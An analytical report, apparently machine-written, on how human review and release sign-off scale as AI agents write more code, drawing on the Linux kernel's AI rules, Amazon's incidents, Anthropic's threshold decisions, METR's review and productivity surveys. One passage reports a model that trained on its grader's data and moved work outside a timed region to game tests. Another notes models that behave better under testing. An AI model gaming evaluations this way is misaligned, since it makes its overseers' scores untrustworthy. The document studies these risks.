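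A single change needs less than a release does. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) suggests four items: the purpose in a sentence or two; proof that the change works; its risk level and which parts AI wrote; and one or two places where a reviewer should look. An author who can't provide these doesn't understand the change well enough to ask for approval. A fifth item listing what nobody tested would make the summary more useful.

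### Who may sign for the Linux kernel

Developers who send a change to the Linux kernel add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify that they have the right to contribute the code under the kernel's license. *AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the kernel's documentation, forbids AI agents from adding this line because only humans can legally certify this. The person submitting the change must review all the AI-generated code, check the licensing, add their own line and take full responsibility.

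The rule came from a discussion at the kernel's 2025 Maintainers Summit and took effect with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Contributors should also disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" tag. Sasha Levin, the developer who promised to write the rule down, did not commit to enforcing it.

The rule establishes who is responsible for a change, but careful review would be difficult to enforce. Reading 2,000 generated lines takes ten hours at 200 lines an hour, and a maintainer can't tell whether the submitter spent ten hours or ten minutes.

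The kernel's instructions for AI assistants that look for bugs are more practical. If the assistant couldn't reproduce a bug, or couldn't build or test its fix, it must say so explicitly, because maintainers lose too much time on unverified reports. It must also leave the person to review whether the bug is a vulnerability, and must never send anything itself. The file service could require its agents to list everything they did not test. The list would fill in part of the "known gaps" line, though the signer would still have to think of gaps the agents missed.

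### Amazon's disputed approval rule

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted code changes.

Amazon calls the reports of new approval requirements false. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

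Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports this denial alongside internal documents obtained by CNBC. The senior vice president responsible wrote in them that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Both accounts could be accurate if Amazon added checks for critical systems without requiring approval for every AI-assisted change, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

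The rule as reported would be a poor model for the file service. It depends on who wrote a change and with what tools, so it treats a new button color the same as a change to the deletion code. If junior engineers submitted 200 of the service's 300 weekly changes, approving them at half an hour each would take 100 hours of senior engineers' time each week. Amazon says its systems allowed one engineer's error to spread further than it should have, which suggests a different remedy. Better limits on the damage would help no matter who or what caused the error.

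### When tests no longer settle a threshold

Signing off a release is harder for AI developers when a model becomes too capable for the tests meant to inform the decision. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If it could, Anthropic's policy required the company to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

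Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule this out, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. The company therefore relied mainly on impressions of the model's work and a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed the model met the threshold, according to the system card, the report published with the model. One internal team critiqued the assessment, and then the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision.

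The survey was weaker than that summary implied. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Somebody who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as somebody who thought it was zero.
- Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, but not the people whose answers implied less risk.
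- One of the five never directly answered the question.
- The survey's wording referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but thought the company's evidence didn't establish this. METR relied partly on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The signers' decision to release the model turned out well, but they had to make it before those months of use, on evidence that METR would not have accepted alone.

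More recent models raise the same difficulty. Anthropic gives two reasons in its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 for concluding that the model does not pose this kind of risk. The company had not seen AI double the pace of its research for a sustained period, and the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones.

By November that margin looked small. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz says close calls about risk categories are still "a function of vibes". He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but he disputes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the research threshold. With an estimate of 1.9 and a limit of 2, the conclusion depends heavily on who is judging. A developer should therefore say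 who made such a judgment, what would have changed it, and who disagreed.

### How approval becomes automatic

If one person has eight hours a week to approve 300 changes, each change gets 96 seconds. That is only enough time to see that the tests passed, so the approval adds nothing beyond the test results.

People also tend to accept automated advice even when they have time to question it. Jarmak describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which some of the 199 participants were made to think for themselves, for example by giving their own answer before seeing the AI's. These interventions reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it, and they mostly helped people who already enjoyed effortful thinking. Explanations of the AI's answer did not reduce over-reliance. Participants gave the most effective interventions the worst ratings, so a company that chose its approval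 process based on what reviewers liked would probably reject the ones that work.

Deadlines make the problem worse. Rosbach and colleagues, whom Jarmak also cites, found that time pressure did not make pathologists follow bad automated advice more often, but it made the resulting errors more severe. Neither experiment concerned software releases, and neither shows how people behave after months of approving the same agent's work. They still support two small changes. The signer should write down the most likely way for the release to fail before reading the agents' recommendation, and should be able to postpone the release without justifying the delay.

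The wording of the sign-off question also matters. A reviewer can answer "Have you reviewed this?" by ticking a box. Jarmak suggests asking which permission changed, and which refused request shows that the boundary still holds. These questions are hard to answer without looking, though a reviewer can still get them wrong.

Approval can also be empty because a rejection doesn't stop the release. The deployment tool may release a rejected change anyway, or another manager may approve it an hour later. Jarmak recommends testing the process by sending a real rejection through it. The file service's team could reject a harmless change once a quarter and check that the tool stops it.

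Finally, the evidence may come from the system under review. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to fix the software that evaluated it and to analyze the results. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for that model, but warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

Tests that a model can cheat illustrate the danger. *Section 2*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in one test the model found the data its grader used and trained on it. In another, it moved the work outside the part of the program that the test was timing. The evaluators noticed and excluded those runs, but signers who saw only a table of scores would have had no reason to question them. Whoever signs for the file service should open three randomly chosen pieces of raw evidence, such as a conversation, a test log and a failed canary, which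 takes perhaps twenty minutes.

### Saving hours and making approval count

Some remedies reduce the time that people spend on approval. Others take extra time but make it more likely that an approval means something. The table uses the file service's 300 changes a week, at half an hour per approval:

| Approach | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Approve every change | 150 |
| Make one decision about the whole week's release | 4 |
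| Approve only the 20 riskiest changes, and check ten others at random | 15 |
| Ask approvers of those 20 for their own judgment first | About 2 extra |
| Plant 20 faulty changes a quarter | About 2.5 extra |
| Have an outsider review the evidence for two days a quarter | About 1.3 extra |

A single weekly decision saves the most time. Four hours allows 48 seconds per change, so the signer has to judge the whole-system evidence and shouldn't claim to have reviewed the code. But refusing the release also delays every good change in it, which puts pressure on the signer to approve. The file service can reduce that pressure by letting the signer remove one component's changes and release the rest.

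Approving only the risky changes saves nearly as much. To decide which changes are risky enough, suppose a change is bad with probability *p*, a reviewer catches a share *d* of bad changes, a bad change costs *L* if released, and a review costs *c*. Approval is worth requiring when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If 1% of changes are bad, reviewers catch 60% of them, and half an hour of review costs $50, then *L* must exceed about $8,300. A broken thumbnail would rarely cost that much, but deleting a customer's files easily could. If tired reviewers catch only 10%, the figure rises to $50,000, so their review is worth paying for in far fewer cases. The formula is only a guide, because nobody can reliably price a privacy breach, and some losses are bad enough to justify approval at any price. Even with a threshold, review hours grow with the number of changes. If agents make ten times as many changes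 and the same share are risky, the risky ones alone take 100 hours a week.

Planted faults can be used to estimate *d*, but an approval rate can't, because approving 99% of changes is correct if 99% of them are good. METR's maintainers accepted 68% of human-written changes. An approval rate far above that is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that anyone is careless.

To measure *d*, somebody prepares 20 faulty changes each quarter, mixes them with the real ones and counts how many the approvers reject. The deployment tool must block all 20 in case an approver accepts one. Approvers should know that planted faults exist, but not which changes contain them. If they catch 12, the estimate is 60%, but with only 20 faults the true figure could be from about 36% to 81%. The faults should resemble mistakes the agents have made, since obvious ones would inflate the estimate.

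Independent assessors also add work and can take a long time. METR spent more than seven weeks on its review, from 6 March to 27 April, and finished long after the release. It still found flaws in the survey that Anthropic's own process had let through, and recommended changes for the next survey, including a "less than 1%" answer option, more respondents and neutral wording.

An assessor's independence depends on the terms of its agreement with the developer. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review but did not use it or remove anything, and METR wants future agreements to cover only sensitive details. Access can also be voluntary. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes the first time that Anthropic left the UK's AI Security Institute out of testing before a release. Mowshowitz's review of the Mythos 5.2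 card, two months later, again has a section on the institute's tests.

The file service could hire an outside security firm for its two days a quarter. The contract should let the firm choose which raw results to see and report to the company's directors without needing the release team's permission. If the firm may also refuse a release, the last line of the form should name the firm.

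## Comparing the five checks when output grows tenfold

Whoever signs a release relies on evidence from several checks. As agents produce more, the human work grows more in some checks than in others. The table lists the human work in each check and, after each colon, what makes that work grow.

| Check | Specification | Interpretation | Sign-off | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property tests | Choosing properties: new requirements | Deciding whether the code or the property is wrong: disputed failures | Accepting untested rules: releases | Rules that nobody wrote down |
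| Fuzzing | Choosing targets: new places where strangers' data enters | Sorting crashes and reviewing fixes: amount of code | Accepting unfixed crashes: size of the backlog | Wrong output without a crash |
| Design review | Stating the system's promises: new features and components | Judging objections: changes to the design | Accepting known risks: changes to the design | Coding mistakes within a sound design |
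| Red-teaming | Defining harms and writing seeds: new abilities | Checking the grader and reading flagged conversations: new models, more runs | Accepting a failure rate: releases | Harms that nobody listed, and models that behave better in tests |
| Staged deployment | Choosing metrics and limits: new ways to hurt users | Explaining bad numbers: failed canaries | Widening or withdrawing: releases | Rare, slow or unmeasured harm |

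### Ten times the code

If agents write ten times the code for the same features, fuzzing needs the most extra human work, because ten times the code can produce ten times the crashes. Models can write the harnesses, reproduce and group the crashes, and draft the fixes, but people still have to review those fixes.

Staged deployment also takes more work, because more canaries fail and people have more numbers to explain. A model can replay copied traffic to find which change caused a failure. The metrics and limits can stay the same.

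Property tests need little extra human work. Once people have agreed on a property, agents can fix the code that breaks it. A person is needed only when a failure suggests that the property itself may be wrong. For example, someone has to decide only once whether the file service accepts a chunk size of 0, however often agents rewrite the function.

Design review needs the same amount of human judgment as long as agents don't change the system's components or guarantees. The amount needed for red-teaming hardly changes either, since it depends on what the assistant can do and which model runs it.

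### Ten times the features

If agents build ten times as many features, property tests and design reviews take most of the extra human hours. An agent can draft properties for shared folders and list the older rules they might break, but a person has to decide which rule takes precedence.

Red-teaming still takes about 100 hours of labelling for each new harm, but many features, such as version history, may add no new harms. Models can write the seeds but can't replace the human labels.

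Fuzzing grows less, because only features that read strangers' data need a new harness, and a model can write it.

Staged deployment can miss more broken features as the system grows. A dozen metrics can cover 50 features reasonably well, but with 500 features, most have no metric of their own and can break without changing any number the team watches. At the 1% false-alarm rate assumed earlier, adding a metric for each feature would stop about 99% of good releases. The team would do better to have a program regularly use each minor feature on a test account and check the result.

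### Where the 98% and 91% figures come from

Developers who use AI heavily merge 98% more changes, and review takes 91% longer, according to two widely cited figures from a 2025 report by Faros, a company that sells software for measuring and managing AI coding. The report used records from over 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams and compared each team's two quarters of least AI use with its two quarters of most AI use.

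Other changes between those quarters could also have affected the results, and Faros reported only the measures that correlated with AI use to a statistically significant degree. Most of the developers used only autocomplete, so the figures mostly describe work before coding agents. Faros found no significant improvement at the company level.

In 2026, Faros made a similar comparison with 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams:

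| Change from low to high AI use | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +21% | +33.7% |
| Changes merged per developer | +98% | +16.2% |
| Time in review | +91% | +199.6% (average), +441.5% (median) |
| Bugs per developer | +9% | +54% |

The newer figure is 16.2%, compared with the earlier 98%. Review time rose by far more than 16.2%, which may be because it usually includes waiting. If reviewers were busy 80% of the time and then received 16.2% more work, they would be busy 93% of the time and, by the queueing formula given earlier, each change would wait more than three times as long. Review time can therefore triple while reviewers' hours rise by only a sixth.

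One of Faros's most alarming figures, a 242.7% rise in incidents per merged change, is doubtful. Faros also reports that monthly incidents rose by only 57.9%. If merges rose by 16.2%, incidents per merge should have risen by about 36%. Faros may have averaged the ratios of individual teams, which would give a team with very few merges as much weight as a busy one.

Osmani's figure of four times the code for a tenth more value comes from GitClear, another vendor, and combines two different comparisons. Daily AI users produced about four times as much code as people who didn't use AI, but they were only about 12% more productive than they had been a year earlier. The evidence that code is growing much faster than requirements is therefore weaker than it appears.

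### Surveys, interviews and public code

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, is more optimistic than Faros. For the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and concluded that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses. Higher AI use was associated with faster delivery but less stable releases. Faros disputes that good practices protect a team, because its records show disciplined teams deteriorating as much as others. DORA relies on people's own reports and Faros on before-and-after comparisons, so neither can establish what AI caused.

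DORA's latest report, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), offers a way to calculate returns. DORA expects productivity to dip at first, partly because of a "verification tax" (the time developers spend checking generated code), and then to rise. The dip could be deep or shallow, and DORA says its length is unpredictable. According to InfoQ (2026), DORA calls its calculations a "high-uncertainty estimate", so a company shouldn't use them to decide how many reviewers it will need.

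Baolin and Harvey's *Balancing AI tensions* reports that, in 1,110 comments from Google engineers in the third quarter of 2025, a common complaint was that the time saved writing code was spent checking it. The comments don't measure the hours involved, and earlier survey questions may have prompted people to write about code generation.

In the interview study *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, the engineer who estimated that review took three to four times as long as generation also estimated that two-thirds of the time went on refining specifications. If both estimates describe the same work, specifying takes about 67% of the time, reviewing 26% and generating 7%. This is one person's impression, from a team with a modern, consistent code base. The study interviewed five people, one of whom became a co-author. In its survey, only 6 of 50 respondents used a structured process from requirements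 to design to tasks, so this way of working was still unusual in late 2025.

In another of the five, agents' changes built up over several months faster than people could review them, and the team eventually had to throw away a substantial feature and rewrite it.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analyses what developers write about code review in blogs and on Reddit. The researchers had a model label passages in a sample of 3,100 documents, then used those passages to build a theory with 67 cause-and-effect relationships. In this theory, heavier loads make reviews shallower, and shallow reviews leave people less skilled at reviewing later. Another proposed relationship is that waiting times get shorter when only risky changes require human approval and longer when every change does. These claims still need to be tested by others. The sources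 include vendors and vocal early adopters, and AI may have written some of the documents.

In public code on GitHub, the same researchers found that the share of merged agent-written changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written changes. But Faros found that merges without any review rose by 31.3% in its customers' companies. The two findings cover different projects and kinds of change, so both could be right. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that their comparison of independent review can reverse, depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer.

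Even a correct count of merged changes can understate the work, because people may also have spent time on changes that were rejected. Lines reports in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* that projects merge AI-assisted changes less than half as often as human ones. LinearB, which produced the figures, sells tools in this market, and other studies have found higher acceptance rates for some agents.

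Nearly all of this evidence concerns people reading individual changes. It is good evidence that reading can't keep up with agents, but weak evidence about the five whole-system checks. The closest data come from the testing company CircleCI. In its newsletter, *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) analysed 22 million automated build-and-test runs from August. Automated checking was catching up, as teams were testing more in each run and their main versions were passing more often after a five-year low. But most teams weren't shipping faster, and work on changes not yet merged had grown by 40% since the first quarter.

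### Human checking as the limit

There are three competing positions on what happens to human work as output grows. The most pessimistic is that human capacity to check results will limit how much useful work AI can do. In the economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because verification is limited by human time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

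Some tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A company still has a reason to use AI for them, because it keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. Suppose an agent can rewrite the file service's deletion code for $5, but checking it properly costs $800. If the company skips the check, it saves $800, but customers may later lose files.

The supply of capable checkers may also shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, so if companies stop hiring juniors, they will have fewer experts later. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI.

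The best evidence for this position in software is the backlog in Project Glasswing, where outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the suspected vulnerabilities after seven months. The strongest objection is that one human judgment can cover an unlimited amount of output. For example, people decided once that ShardStore's saved data must survive a crash, and that decision covered millions of random tests. Catalini and colleagues partly accept this, since they expect better monitoring tools to let each expert check more. The limit they describe applies best to judgments that nobody can reuse, such as whether an unfamiliar crash matters or what a new feature should do.

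### Moving the work to specification

A more hopeful view is that people will write specifications instead of reading code, because specifications are shorter and remain useful when the code changes. An essay published by O'Reilly argues that human judgment matters most at the beginning of a project, when people find out what customers need, and at the end, when they verify that the system provides it. People still have to update the specification whenever a bug leads to a new test or customers explain more clearly what they want.

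ShardStore's reference models, at 1% of the code, are the best evidence for this position. Osmani describes a more extreme example. Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer, ships about 40 changes a day with 20 to 30 agents and has largely stopped reviewing code. He writes detailed plans, has an automated gate check the results, and steps in when an agent gets stuck. But he works alone, without an old system to maintain or colleagues who need to understand it.

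Programmers often object that a sufficiently detailed specification is itself a program. A program is a description precise enough for a machine to carry out, and a specification that settles every choice must be equally precise. Writing one could therefore amount to programming in another language, taking as long and producing as many mistakes.

The objection holds for some components but not others. A specification for sorting only has to say that the result contains the same files and that they are in alphabetical order. Those two conditions stay the same whether the sorting code has 20 lines or 2,000, because they don't specify the method. But the specification for a price list with 200 special cases must list all 200, and the program contains little else. For the file service, specifications should save a lot of work on storage code and only a little on billing rules. Its developers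 could compare the length of the specification with that of the code for one component of each kind before planning around an average.

Specifications also don't replace an understanding of the code. Some of the developers whose writing Agarwal and colleagues studied warn that people who check only the intent and architecture lose track of how the code works, even when they check carefully. They need that knowledge when the service fails in a way the specification didn't cover.

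### Letting models write the specifications

The third possibility is that models will also write and check specifications, leaving people only a few decisions about purpose. *A Model of the AI-Native SDLC*, from the software-delivery company Develocity, predicts that deciding what to build will become the bottleneck once verification, review and release keep pace with coding. Monperrus expects a smaller shift, in which agents do routine checks but developers become "specifiers" who state requirements precisely.

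Models already do much of this work. Abenhaïm's agent wrote its own specification, and AI audits caught errors in formal statements that experts had missed.

The strongest objection is that a model can't reliably infer what nobody has told it. Osmani points out that AI reviewers rarely notice unwritten requirements, and Catalini and colleagues warn that a second model may share the first one's assumptions. Monperrus would use specialised reviewing models for security and leave ethical questions to requirements work and monitoring after release. That reduces the work of reviewing code but gives people more work setting requirements and monitoring results.

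People may also need to make more than "a few" decisions about purpose. The one-sentence requirement for password-reset links left at least four open. At four decisions each, 500 requirements would need 2,000. If a model generated the right questions and people spent five minutes answering each one, the answers would take 167 hours, less than the 200 hours the file service now spends specifying 50 requirements. If a filter also kept the time spent on findings at 200 hours, the 400 hours spent on the service's 100 release decisions would be more than half of the human work.

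This position could be right about the hours, but only if the models' questions cover nearly everything that matters, and current evidence doesn't establish that they do. For now, it is safer to assume that the work on new features moves to specification. Human capacity still limits the work wherever findings need individual judgment.

### Measuring whether work has fallen

A team can find out what is happening in its own case. Review hours alone won't tell it, because a fall could mean that people are doing the work elsewhere or have stopped doing it. Four measurements together distinguish these cases:

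| Measurement | Work has fallen | Work has moved | People are skipping work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per requirement, by task | Total falls | Total stays level, but one task shrinks and another grows | Total falls |
| Findings left unread | No rise | No rise | Rise |
| Faults that reach customers | No rise | No rise | Rise, perhaps months later |
| Specification faults found after coding starts | No rise | No rise | Rise |

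Suppose the file service team now spends 440 hours on 50 requirements, or 8.8 hours each, and a year later spends 660 hours on 100, or 6.6 hours each. That is a saving of 25% per requirement, not counting unread findings. If 300 findings are still unread and each would take half an hour, the team has put off 150 hours of work. Including those hours raises the later figure to 8.1 hours per requirement and cuts the saving to 8%.

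Everyone who corrects agents' work, including managers, should record their hours for two ordinary weeks each quarter. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. A log that covered only developers would miss the leaders' hours. The same survey found that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Both findings rely on people's own estimates, so a log of actual hours would be better evidence.

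The team should count faults for the same length of time after each release, since there has been more time to find faults in older releases. For each fault that reaches customers, somebody can take ten minutes to record whether the specification was wrong, a check missed the fault, a finding went unread, or the signer knew about the fault and accepted it. If an email scanner uses up a customer's reset link and the service is behaving as specified, the fault is in the specification, and more fuzzing won't prevent similar faults.
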